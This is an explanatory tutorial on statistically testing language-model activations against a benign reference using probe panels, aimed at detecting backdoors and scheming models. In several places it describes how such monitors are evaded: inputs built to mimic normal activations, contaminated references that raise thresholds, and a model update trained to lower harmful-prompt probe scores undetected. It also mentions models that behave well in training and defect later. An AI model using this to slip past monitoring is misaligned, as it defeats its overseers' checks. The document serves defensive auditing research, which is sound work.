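# Testing whether a model's activations deviate from a benign reference across many probes

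## Background: activations, probes and the question being tested

To test a language model for anomalies, an auditor records its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The auditor condenses them into scores with small functions called probes, then compares those scores with the scores of inputs or models assumed to be harmless (the benign reference), and flags any large enough difference. The main advantage of this method is that it needs no examples of the bad behaviour. Someone auditing a new model usually has plenty of ordinary text but doesn't know what a hidden fault would look like. Because the auditor also doesn't know where to look, they use many probes at once. Most of the statistics concerns how to do that without frequent false alarms.

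### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of d numbers, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. "Activations" are intermediate values like these, computed on a particular text, and in most work on probes the word means the residual stream after a chosen layer. The width d of the residual stream ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

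The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. It makes more sense to measure how far an activation lies along some direction, and a linear probe does exactly this. Write h for the activation, w for a vector of d weights and b for a constant. The score is

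$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

In an example with three dimensions instead of thousands, h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 0.4) and b = −0.2, so the score is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. If the probe is a yes/no classifier, a sigmoid function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1 (here 0.73), which can be read as a probability.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what each layer contributes. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) fits a probe in a typical way. The positive examples are prompts that evoke a concept, the negative examples are closely matched prompts that leave it out, and training finds the w and b that separate them. A small dataset can be enough, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which builds a direction from 16 pairs of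 prompts. Each pair poses the same task once as if in real use and once as if in a test.

A text has many tokens, each with its own activation, so a probe also needs a pooling rule to produce one score for the whole text. Two common rules are averaging the score over all tokens and using only the last token. The choice can matter a lot. For one of the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the last-token probe performed near chance in all but the first few layers, and the experimenters added an averaged version for that model. In practice, a probe consists of w, b, a layer and a pooling rule, and a comparison with a reference only makes sense if all four stay fixed.

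Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes for detecting cyber-attack requests cost over 10,000 times less than language models doing the same classification. They also report that the work informed probes that Google DeepMind now runs on live Gemini traffic.

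Probes are also fairly stable under numerical noise. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran identical text through three open models while varying the batch size and numerical precision, neither of which should matter. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size alone moved the activations by roughly 1%, yet only 0.076% of probe verdicts on prompts changed across all the settings. When the models generated their own text, however, rounding sometimes changed a token, and after that the two runs were processing different text. A test that adds up tiny shifts over hundreds of probes could be more sensitive to this noise than single verdicts, which are a coarse measure. Khatri found no consistent direction in the noise, which is reassuring for tests that average over inputs, but the study didn't include any such tests.

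### Where a panel of probes comes from

A probe panel is a set of p probes read together. The direct way to build one is to list concepts and train a probe for each. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed seven models for over 100 features, including the programming language of a source file, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) aims at a broad set of concept probes for monitoring, and notes that a labelled dataset can be reused to train probes for any model. Much of the difficulty is in choosing negative examples. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians may learn to detect people in general if the negatives are random words, or to respond to anything political if they are all names of other people.

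A list of concepts covers only what its compiler thought of, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn directions from the activations themselves. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and calls the dictionary's units features. Each feature is close to a linear probe, because the SAE computes its value as w·h + b and then sets it to zero unless it is large enough.

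SAE panels are very large. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses 32,000 features for the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2, about 43 features per dimension. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 features over the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Only about 100 of the roughly 16,000 features in a layer are active on a typical token, so over 99% of the panel is exactly zero. The features also don't capture all of the activation. On the prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. An anomaly in the unexplained part could leave every feature unchanged.

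Principal components are the directions along which a sample of activations varies most, ranked by how much it varies along each. Finding them requires neither labels nor a second network. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses 42 readouts of several kinds, including six concept probes and twelve random directions from bands of principal components, the lowest of which covers ranks 1,000 to 3,000. It includes meaningless directions because any writer can raise a sentiment probe's reading by writing cheerful text, but there is no such obvious way to raise the reading along a random direction.

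Finally, a panel can consist of single neurons, the units inside each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is the part of the layer that processes one token at a time. The MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so a single coordinate may well be meaningful here, unlike in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as Python code, but also many, mainly in early layers, that respond to unrelated phrases. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), SAE features are substantially easier to interpret than either neurons or principal components. Ease of interpretation helps with explaining a flag but matters less for raising one, since a test needs only that each score has a stable distribution on benign data.

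### Testing one probe

Suppose a probe for talk of hacking gives benign inputs an average score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the scores follow a bell curve. A new input scores 3.1. The null hypothesis is that this input comes from the same distribution as the benign ones. Its score lies 2.2 standard deviations from the benign mean, and the p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least that far out in either direction: about 0.028. (It is not the probability that the input is benign, which depends on how common bad inputs are.)

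An auditor who flags every p-value below 0.05 flags scores more than 1.96 standard deviations from the benign mean. The false positive rate, the share of benign inputs flagged, is then 5%. Power is the share of deviant inputs flagged, and it depends on how deviant they are. If deviant inputs score 3.0 on average, two standard deviations above the benign mean, with the same spread, power is about 52%. Engineers who build classifiers often quote the false negative rate instead, which is one minus the power.

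The two error rates trade off against each other. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same probe catches only 10% of the same bad inputs. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted mix of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false positives.

Research papers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots power against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC equals the probability that a random bad input looks more anomalous than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the hacking example, with distance from the benign mean as the measure of anomaly, AUROC is about 0.86. The same probe misses 90% of bad inputs at the stricter threshold, so AUROC alone doesn't show whether a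 detector is usable when false alarms have to be rare.

### Testing a hundred probes

With p probes there are p scores, on different scales. To make them comparable, the auditor subtracts from each score s_j the reference mean μ_j for that probe and divides by the standard error:

$$z_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\mathrm{SE}_j}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, p$$

The list (z₁, …, z_p) is the deviation vector. For the single probe above, it has one entry, 2.2. If the suspect is benign, each entry varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The null hypothesis for the whole panel is that every entry has a true mean of zero.

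The obvious procedure is to test each entry at 5% and flag the suspect if any of them fails. This goes wrong quickly. If the probes are independent, a benign suspect passes one test with probability 0.95 and all 100 with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

If each probe has a 5% false positive rate, ten independent probes have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive on a benign suspect. With 100 probes, the average is five false positives, and an SAE layer with 16,000 features would produce around 800 if its features behaved the same way. Real probes overlap, which changes the chance of at least one false positive. If all 100 probes were copies of one another, that chance would stay at 5%. Real panels lie somewhere between identical and independent probes. A panel with more linear probes than the activation has dimensions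 cannot be independent, because some of its scores are exact combinations of others.

One fix is to make each test stricter. Testing every probe at the 0.05% level keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%, but raises the cut-off from 1.96 to about 3.48 standard errors. A probe shifted by two standard errors then crosses the cut-off 7% of the time, down from 52%. How much this loss of detection matters depends on how many probes the deviation affects. A sparse deviation, concentrated in a few probes, may still be large enough in those probes to cross the stricter cut-off. If the deviation is dense, meaning spread over a large share of the panel, it may not push any single probe past the cut-off, and the evidence for it then lies in the deviation vector as a whole.

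### Input, batch or model

The same formula applies to three different questions, but the standard error comes from a different source in each. When the question is whether an input is unusual, the standard error is the spread of scores among benign inputs.

To test whether a batch of n inputs is unusual, the auditor averages each score over the batch. If the inputs are independent, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √n. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is too small to detect in one input but amounts to two standard errors in the average of 100. Averaging can also hide a single unusual input. If one input lies five standard deviations out and the other 99 are ordinary, the average moves by only half a standard error.

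To answer "is this model unusual?", the auditor runs the same prompts through the suspect model and through benign models, and judges the suspect's deviation against the spread between the benign models, since two benign training runs never produce quite the same activations. This is the hardest of the questions, partly because the auditor may never see the input that sets off the bad behaviour. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the text contains a secret trigger. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* distinguishes recognising the trigger when it arrives from finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", and predicts that recognising the trigger will be radically easier.

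### The normal reason for an output

That post also introduced the idea to AI safety. Paul Christiano wrote it in 2022 to describe the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.) In his example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In all of the model's trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. When the model predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, the diamond may be safe, or a robber may have swapped in a fake. The prediction is the same either way, so the output can't be used to tell the two apart. Christiano's proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to check whether the model made its prediction for the normal reason.

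Formally, f is some property of the model's output, D is the trusted dataset and x* is the new input. The task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, and how much comes from something new. This differs from ordinary outlier detection because ARC is looking for anomalies in how the model processes x*. The model can use an abnormal mechanism on a harmless-looking input, or its normal mechanism on a bizarre one. Christiano hoped the method would catch a model that behaves well in training only because it calculates that it must, and stops behaving well once it is in use.

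Doing this properly requires a precise notion of what explains an output, and ARC did not have an adequate one in 2022. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a later essay by a former ARC researcher, says that the group still had nothing close to a working algorithm for general anomalies.

In practice, people can use a statistical test of whether a model's activations are in the normal range as a stand-in for testing whether it behaved for the normal reason. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) states the underlying assumption as a hypothesis that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. The paper reports mixed results with such detectors.

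The substitution can fail in both directions. Activations may be strange for a harmless reason, which is a problem for the original proposal too. ARC concedes that if nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted data, a clever and honest defence against a robber may look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. The former ARC researcher suspects that even a slightly unfamiliar drill would set off the alarm. An abnormal mechanism may also produce activations that look ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) treats this as the shared weakness of all tests on internal representations, and cites work in which attackers crafted inputs that produced harmful behaviour while imitating normal activation patterns. A probe panel is more vulnerable to this because it records only p scores from each activation.

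Keenan and colleagues therefore measure something closer to the reason for the model's output. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the loss (the model's prediction error) on the new input and on trusted examples. If both depend on the same mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the new output. This is still a proxy, but it doesn't rely on the activations looking unusual.

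*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* raises another doubt, about models that scheme. Such a model may behave well in training because this serves its long-term aims, and later turn on its operators for the same reason, so there may be no abnormal reason to detect. This objection is weaker against a test on activations, which requires only that the model's internal state differ somewhere between cooperating and defecting, and it is at least plausible that it does. But a new topic, an unfamiliar language or a much longer prompt also changes the internal state, and the test cannot distinguish these changes from defection unless the benign reference already includes them.

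## What counts as benign: building the reference distribution

The benign reference supplies a mean and a standard error for each probe. The mean is usually easy to estimate, but the standard error is harder because it has to cover every harmless way the suspect may differ from the reference. An auditor who leaves one out will get false alarms with very small p-values.

### Variation between benign models

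Suppose the question is whether a model is unusual, and the auditor has run n prompts through it and averaged one probe's scores. Chance enters in two places. Benign models differ from one another, and τ is the standard deviation of their true average scores. Prompts differ too, and σ is the standard deviation of scores across prompts within one model. If the two sources are independent, the n-prompt average of a randomly chosen benign model has variance τ² + σ²/n. Treating the reference mean as known,

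$$z = \frac{\text{suspect mean} - \text{reference mean}}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

More prompts shrink only the second term under the square root.

If τ = 0.10, σ = 1 and n = 10,000, and a suspect's mean is 0.10 above the reference, the prompts contribute a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. An auditor who omits τ therefore gets z = 10, which looks like overwhelming evidence. With τ included, the standard error is 0.1005 and z is about 1. Roughly a third of benign models lie at least that far from the mean, and using a million prompts would barely change z. At the 5% level, an auditor who omits τ would flag about 85% of benign models.

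The z of 10 is calculated correctly and justifies rejecting the hypothesis that the suspect has exactly the same mean as the reference, but that hypothesis is false for practically every retrained model. To learn whether the suspect is unusual among benign models, the auditor needs several benign models, because the unit of replication (the thing an experiment repeats independently) is the model here, not the prompt. Running the same prompts through both models reduces the error due to σ, because prompts that score high in one model tend to score high in the other, but it doesn't reduce the error due to τ.

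Fine-tuning experiments in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) give a rough idea of how large τ might be in real activations. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, and measured how far the average activation on benign prompts moved. With each of the 4,096 coordinates scaled to a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the average moved by 28.9 after 25 training steps and by 16.1 after 400. Dividing by √4,096 = 64 gives a typical movement of 0.45 and 0.25 standard deviations per coordinate, well above the 0.10 in the example. These figures measure one fine-tune's drift from its base, not the spread among many fine-tunes, and a few coordinates may account for much of the drift. Still, they suggest that τ = 0.10 is not a pessimistic choice.

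Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured a spread between models directly, though in behaviour and not in activations. They try to predict, before training, whether a fine-tuning dataset will make a model misbehave, so they need a rule for deciding afterwards whether it did. For each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour they put 200 multiple-choice questions to the model, sampled 20 answers to each, and recorded how often it picked the one misaligned option. A paired test over the 200 questions turned out to be too sensitive, since a rise of about half a percentage point could already be significant. They therefore added a second condition. They fine-tuned each model on six harmless question-and-answer datasets (astronomy, law, music theory and so on) and required the rise to exceed

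$$\text{floor} = \text{mean benign drift} + K \times \text{SD of benign drift}$$

The formula for z adds σ²/n and τ² together, but this rule handles them separately, using the paired test for σ²/n and the floor for τ². Choosing K involved splitting the six harmless fine-tunes into halves in all 20 possible ways, setting the floor on one half and counting false positives on the other. K is the smallest value that kept the average false positive rate at or below 5%. In a further round of cross-validation, the resulting false positive rate was 0.76%. Both K and the floor vary by model. The floor is close to zero on very stable models, and 15% of the misbehaviours that passed both conditions after non-benign training rose by less than one percentage point.

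### Rank p-values and exchangeability

Turning z into a p-value requires an assumption about the shape of the benign distribution, usually a bell curve. Ranks avoid this. In the construction that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, the auditor computes an anomaly score for the suspect and for each of M benign references, with larger scores meaning more unusual. The p-value is

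$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference scores at least as extreme as the suspect's}\}}{M + 1}$$

If there are 19 benign models and the suspect scores higher than all of them, p = 1/20 = 0.05. If two of the 19 score higher than the suspect, p = 3/20 = 0.15. The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the suspect itself. If the suspect is benign, it is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. Without the added 1, a suspect that scored highest would get p = 0, which would wrongly imply that a benign model could never score highest.

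This reasoning relies on exchangeability, meaning that if the suspect is benign, swapping it with any of the reference models would not change the joint distribution of the scores. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't necessary. Twenty fine-tunes of the same base model share its quirks and can still be exchangeable with one another. Exchangeability fails when something harmless sets the suspect apart from the reference models, such as a longer training run or a later release date.

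When exchangeability holds, the probability that a benign suspect gets a p-value of t or less is at most t, for any t, any scoring rule and any distribution. A poor scoring rule makes the test weak but not invalid. The only other condition is that the auditor fits the scoring rule on different data from the references used for ranking. These p-values are called conformal p-values, after the wider family of methods they belong to.

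The guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets the auditor might have drawn. In any particular set of 19 models, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the highest score falls below the 90th percentile of benign models generally, in which case the auditor will flag more than 10% of benign suspects tested against that set. Test results that share a reference set are also dependent on one another, and Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this limits which corrections for multiple testing are valid.

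### A hundred probes and too few models

With M benign references, a rank p-value can't be smaller than 1/(M + 1), which is a serious problem when testing many probes. The Bonferroni correction divides a 5% significance level across 100 probes, so each is tested at 0.05%. Reaching p ≤ 1/2,000 on any probe takes at least 1,999 benign models. With fewer, even an enormous deviation can't be flagged. For 16,000 SAE features, the minimum rises to 319,999. These numbers are manageable when the references are prompts, but each reference model requires a training run, and an auditor may have only five or twenty. Several methods work with fewer references, but each has its own assumption or drawback.

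One option is to assume that each probe's scores follow a normal distribution and extrapolate into its tail. The auditor estimates each probe's mean and standard deviation from the M benign models and uses the t distribution to allow for the error in both estimates. If the assumption is right, this works with very few models, but fewer models mean higher cut-offs. For 100 probes, the Bonferroni cut-off rises from 3.48 standard deviations to about 4.0 when the estimates come from 30 models, and to about 8.6 when they come from six. The auditor also can't check whether the assumption holds in the tail, because 30 models contain almost no information about one-in-2,000 events. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software package has a related option, which fits a smooth curve to the reference scores and so can produce arbitrarily small p-values. They note that this option loses the conformal guarantee.

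Another option is to standardise each probe's scores and pool the reference values across probes. With 100 probes and 30 benign models, this gives 3,000 values, so a rank-based p-value can be as low as 1/3,001. Pooling assumes that every probe's scores have the same distribution shape, which is doubtful for a panel that mixes ordinary concept probes with SAE features that are nearly always zero. The 3,000 values are also far from independent, because one odd benign model contributes 100 odd values.

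A milder form of pooling borrows only information about spread. Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses it in a detector that reads the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights, without running the model, and tries to name a token of the secret trigger. The detector scores each of roughly 50,000 tokens by how strongly the weight changes act on it, then standardises that score using differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give only ten pairs, so some tokens will have a tiny standard deviation by chance. Khilar raises any standard deviation below the 20th percentile to that percentile, which keeps these tokens from rising to the top of the ranking. Standardisation is essential because the raw token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes are highly correlated (0.78). In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised scores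 found all three triggers, while the raw scores found none.

The option that needs the fewest benign models is to reduce the whole deviation vector to a single number, such as its largest entry in absolute value, and rank only that number. This leaves one test instead of 100, so 19 benign models are enough for a 5% level. Correlations between probes need no separate treatment because each benign model's complete vector already includes them. Khilar uses this idea too. The detector takes each token's highest score over several places in the network, and the null distribution uses the same maximum for each pair of clean models, so it already accounts for picking the largest of many scores. The drawbacks are that a flag no longer identifies which probe is responsible, and that the choice of summary determines which deviations the test can detect.

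Ranking a summary is only fair if the benign models go through the same steps as the suspect. Suppose the auditor computes means and standard deviations from M benign models, then uses them to standardise those same models. No member of a sample can lie more than (M − 1)/√M sample standard deviations from the sample mean, a limit of 2.04 for six models and 4.25 for 20. This limit doesn't apply to a new benign model, so it will look too extreme next to the models used to set the scale. One remedy is to standardise each of the M + 1 models, including the suspect, against the other M, and then rank the results.

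Simulation can replace some of the missing models. Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, tests whether a single vector of measurements fits a Gaussian distribution, and shows that plugging in an estimated mean and covariance makes the pooled tests invalid. A parametric bootstrap fixes this. The analyst simulates a new reference sample and a new test vector from the fitted Gaussian, repeats the estimation, recomputes the statistic, and does this many times to find the cut-off. This gives an unlimited supply of simulated benign vectors, but it changes the null hypothesis to one in which the suspect fits the Gaussian model. The test may therefore reject a benign suspect only because benign models aren't Gaussian. With ranks, the null hypothesis is only that the suspect is exchangeable with the reference.

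Pournaderi also lists rules for merging p-values that are valid under any dependence between them, including Bonferroni and doubling the average p-value. If the suspect is more extreme than every benign model on all 100 probes, the doubled average is 2/(M + 1), so 39 benign models are enough to reach 0.05. But the average must be 0.025 or less, and a few probes with ordinary p-values are enough to push it above that. Doubling the average would therefore help only against a deviation that is both dense and large.

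### A different training recipe

All of these methods assume that a benign suspect comes from the same population as the reference models. A common reason this assumption fails is that the suspect was trained with a different recipe. Khilar's detector can also test whether a model has a backdoor at all, by comparing the model's highest score with the highest score among held-out clean models. This test caught every backdoor in the study, with no false positives, as long as the clean models used the same learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training). In a later test of six clean models, two had been trained at a quarter of that rate, and the detector wrongly flagged both, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold.

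The cause was the overall size of the weight changes, which is unrelated to backdoors. Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes, at each place in the network, to the median size among the clean models before comparing them. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at double the usual rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. This is encouraging, but zero false positives among six clean models is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The detector also uses weights, not activations. An auditor with a probe panel could try something similar by dividing each deviation vector by its length, but this would discard any part of a real deviation that consists of an overall increase in size.

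Some differences in training matter more than others. In Khilar's experiments, the clean models did not have to share the suspect's task. But the training data can change activations a great deal. Shire and Kim put a probe for harmful requests on Mistral-7B, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then fine-tuned the model. After 25 steps, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target with Alpaca and 21 times the target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. A reference made only of Alpaca-style fine-tunes would probably lead an auditor to flag a model whose developers had only given it safety training. An auditor can go further and build the reference by fine-tuning a clean model to match the suspect.

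### A reference from an older model

Companies often replace their models, and a probe fitted to the old model may keep running on the new one. In their main experiments, Shire and Kim trained linear probes to separate harmful from benign prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then swapped in the model's next public version without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

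The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the original Mistral-7B was replaced by its instruction-following version. The probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911, because harmful prompts still scored higher than benign ones, but all the scores had moved relative to the threshold. In the opposite case, an update of the instruction-following Mistral from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. Hardware does not explain these shifts, since running identical weights on two types of GPU changed the false positive rate by less than 0.3%.

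Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons, which mostly replaced a base model with its instruction-following version. The other two came from the remaining nine comparisons, which updated models, most of which had already been trained to follow instructions. The two groups also differ in how the prompts were formatted, and Shire and Kim decline to conclude that later updates are safer.

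Most of the change in the false positive rate between the old and new models can be predicted from the mean and standard deviation of their benign scores. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old model's benign scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new model's, then computed the resulting false positive rate. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73.0% when they matched only the mean. An auditor who compares only average scores could therefore miss a change in spread that matters for individual inputs.

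A deployer can check for this kind of damage without any labelled harmful examples. Shire and Kim ran the stored benign prompts through the new model, fitted a bell curve to the scores and estimated the new false positive rate from its tail. Over 156 combinations of update and layer, this method raised an alarm in 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and raised no alarm in 89.8% of the others. Counting the flagged prompts directly did about equally well (93.6% and 88.6%), which gives some support for using bell-curve tails at the 1% level, though not at 0.05%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, caught 96.6% of the damaging updates but raised no alarm for only 54.3% of the harmless ones. With a thousand or more prompts and no allowance for τ, such a test reacts to differences too small to matter, which is the same problem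 as in the z = 10 case.

Resetting the threshold using the new model's scores on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. This is the right approach for testing whether an input is unusual for the new model, but it would be a mistake when the auditor suspects the new model itself, because re-centring the scores on that model's results for benign prompts subtracts the deviation the auditor is looking for.

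### Prompt mix, length and format

The benign prompts also have to resemble the ones the auditor will test. XSTest includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, like "how do I kill a Python process?" A probe whose threshold flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts flagged 5.3% of these safe prompts before the Mistral update and 48% after it. A conformal p-value computed from ordinary prompts, though valid for other ordinary prompts, would be badly wrong for the ones in XSTest.

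*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) explicitly defines the population its prompts are drawn from. The study looks for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model, that respond to constructs such as a for loop. A program generates the prompts, drawing identifiers, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates found in about 250,000 public Python files, and logs every draw. A neuron's reading is the difference between its average response to the construct and its average response to the same word in another role (in a comment, for instance), divided by its standard deviation on ordinary code.

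Wilam generates the whole set of prompts twice and uses the distance between the two resulting profiles as a unit of noise. The log makes it possible to calculate the profile for a different mixture of prompts without running the model again. Changing the mixture moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, so two auditors with reasonable but different ideas of ordinary code would typically disagree by more than twice the amount expected from sampling error.

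Prompt length matters partly because it changes where in the prompt activations are read. The same function name can occur on the first line of a short prompt or twenty lines into a long one, and a neuron's usual activation level and spread differ between the two. Wilam therefore estimates the mean and standard deviation separately for each type of token and each fifth of the prompt. An auditor can similarly compare long prompts only with long prompts, but this leaves fewer references for each comparison.

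Generated prompts are not always independent replicates. Wilam builds each construct's prompts from eight core snippets with varying surroundings, so it has only eight independent examples of each construct, however many prompts it generates. It therefore computes uncertainty intervals by resampling the snippets, not the individual prompts.

A model update can change the prompt format as well as the weights. In three of the updates that Shire and Kim examined, the new version came with a different chat template or default system message. After those updates, the probes flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.4 to 10.4 times as often as before, and there was no way to separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new template or system message.

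### Fitting and calibrating on the same data

A probe fits its own training examples better than new ones. If an auditor trains a probe on a set of benign prompts and reuses them as the reference, the reference scores will be too good, and new benign prompts will look suspicious by comparison. With thousands of coordinates and only hundreds of examples, the effect can be very large. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) simulates two groups of data with identical distributions in 768 dimensions. Estimating and evaluating the distance between the groups on the same 300 examples gave 3.24 standard deviations, where the true value was zero. Using separate halves of the data reduced this to 0.50.

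The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the data into folds and scores each fold with a probe trained on the others. Hai and Li found that this helps but doesn't give correct error rates. They train probes to detect markers of gender, race, religion and age in six language models, and test whether the AUC (the same quantity as AUROC) is above the chance value of 0.5. For a fixed probe and fresh data with n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the AUC has a null standard deviation of

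$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

With 150 of each, σ₀ is 0.033, and the 5% cut-off is an AUC of about 0.555. This formula may not hold under cross-validation, because the labels in one fold help train the probe that scores another. To measure the error, Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random noise. The actual standard deviation was 1.20 to 1.31 times σ₀, and tests at a nominal 5% level gave false positives 6.7% to 10.0% of the time.

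They made a larger error in an earlier version, where they repeated the cross-validation with five random splits and treated the results as five independent samples, although all five came from the same data. That test had a false positive rate of 22% to 37%. They now use 1.4σ₀ as the standard deviation, which moves the cut-off in the example to about 0.577 and keeps the measured false positive rate at or below 5%, except in a setup that duplicated data points.

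A 25% inflation in the deviations may matter little for one probe, but its effect accumulates over a panel. Suppose an auditor sums the squares of 100 independent deviations whose true standard deviation is 1.25 instead of 1. The total for a benign suspect will average 156 instead of 100. With correct scaling, the total would have a standard deviation of about 14, so the average benign suspect appears to be about four standard deviations above the mean.

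Small overlaps can also be harmless. Chen and colleagues noticed that the health dataset, one of six harmless datasets they used to calculate their floor, was also in their test set. Removing it from the calculation changed 8 of 426 labels and left their results nearly the same. All eight changes were in the expected direction, because the health dataset had raised the floor for some combinations of model and misbehaviour, and rises that had fallen below it counted once it was lowered.

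### A reference that contains the fault

If some of the reference models assumed to be benign have the same fault as the suspect, the suspect looks normal. With 19 reference models, a single bad one that scores higher than the suspect raises the suspect's lowest possible p-value from 0.05 to 0.10, so the test can no longer flag the suspect at the 5% level. Means and standard deviations are just as fragile. If one of six reference models deviates by a large amount D and the other five don't deviate at all, the standard deviation grows in proportion to D, and a suspect that also deviates by D has a z of 2.04 however large D is. The 5% cut-off for six reference models is about 2.8, so the test will always miss this suspect.

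Shire and Kim deliberately contaminated the benign prompts used to reset a probe's threshold. They replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest. The probe then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with at least 35% when the reference was clean. A threshold for a 1% false positive rate lies near the tenth-highest score in the reference, and the planted prompts took the top ten places, which raised the threshold. Harmful prompts included by accident would presumably do less damage than ones chosen for their high scores, but a 1% error rate in a "benign" dataset is not unusual.

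A reference may also be clean but contain no prompts that would reveal the fault. In another of Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled the model update trained the new version so that one category of harmful prompts got lower probe scores, while everything else stayed close to normal. For one of the three categories they tried, this worked in three of five training runs without triggering either the AUROC check or the check on benign scores. A small set of labelled harmful prompts that the attacker had not seen did reveal it, although Shire and Kim designed that check only after they had scored the attack.

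When the references are whole models, it can be impossible to detect contamination by comparing them with the suspect. If the base model has a backdoor and its fine-tunes inherit it, the suspect and all the references share the backdoor, so it doesn't appear in the deviation vector. Khilar assumes that the auditor can trust the base model, and any method that compares fine-tunes of one base needs the same assumption.

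### Checking the test on data with nothing to find

An auditor can catch some of these errors by running the complete procedure where the right answer is "no deviation". Wilam requires two such checks before any profile is interpreted. The scrambled-label check shuffles the labels that mark whether each prompt contains the construct or only the word, then computes the profile again. The split-half check divides a single set of prompts into halves and computes a "profile" from the difference between them. The real profile has to exceed the 95th percentile of the profiles from each check. Otherwise, the arithmetic or the sampling alone could have produced it. Seven further checks measure how much the profile depends on factors such as prompt length and the number of prompts, and their results limit which comparisons an auditor can make. For example, if a construct is sensitive to length, its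 prompts can't be used in comparisons between prompts of different lengths.

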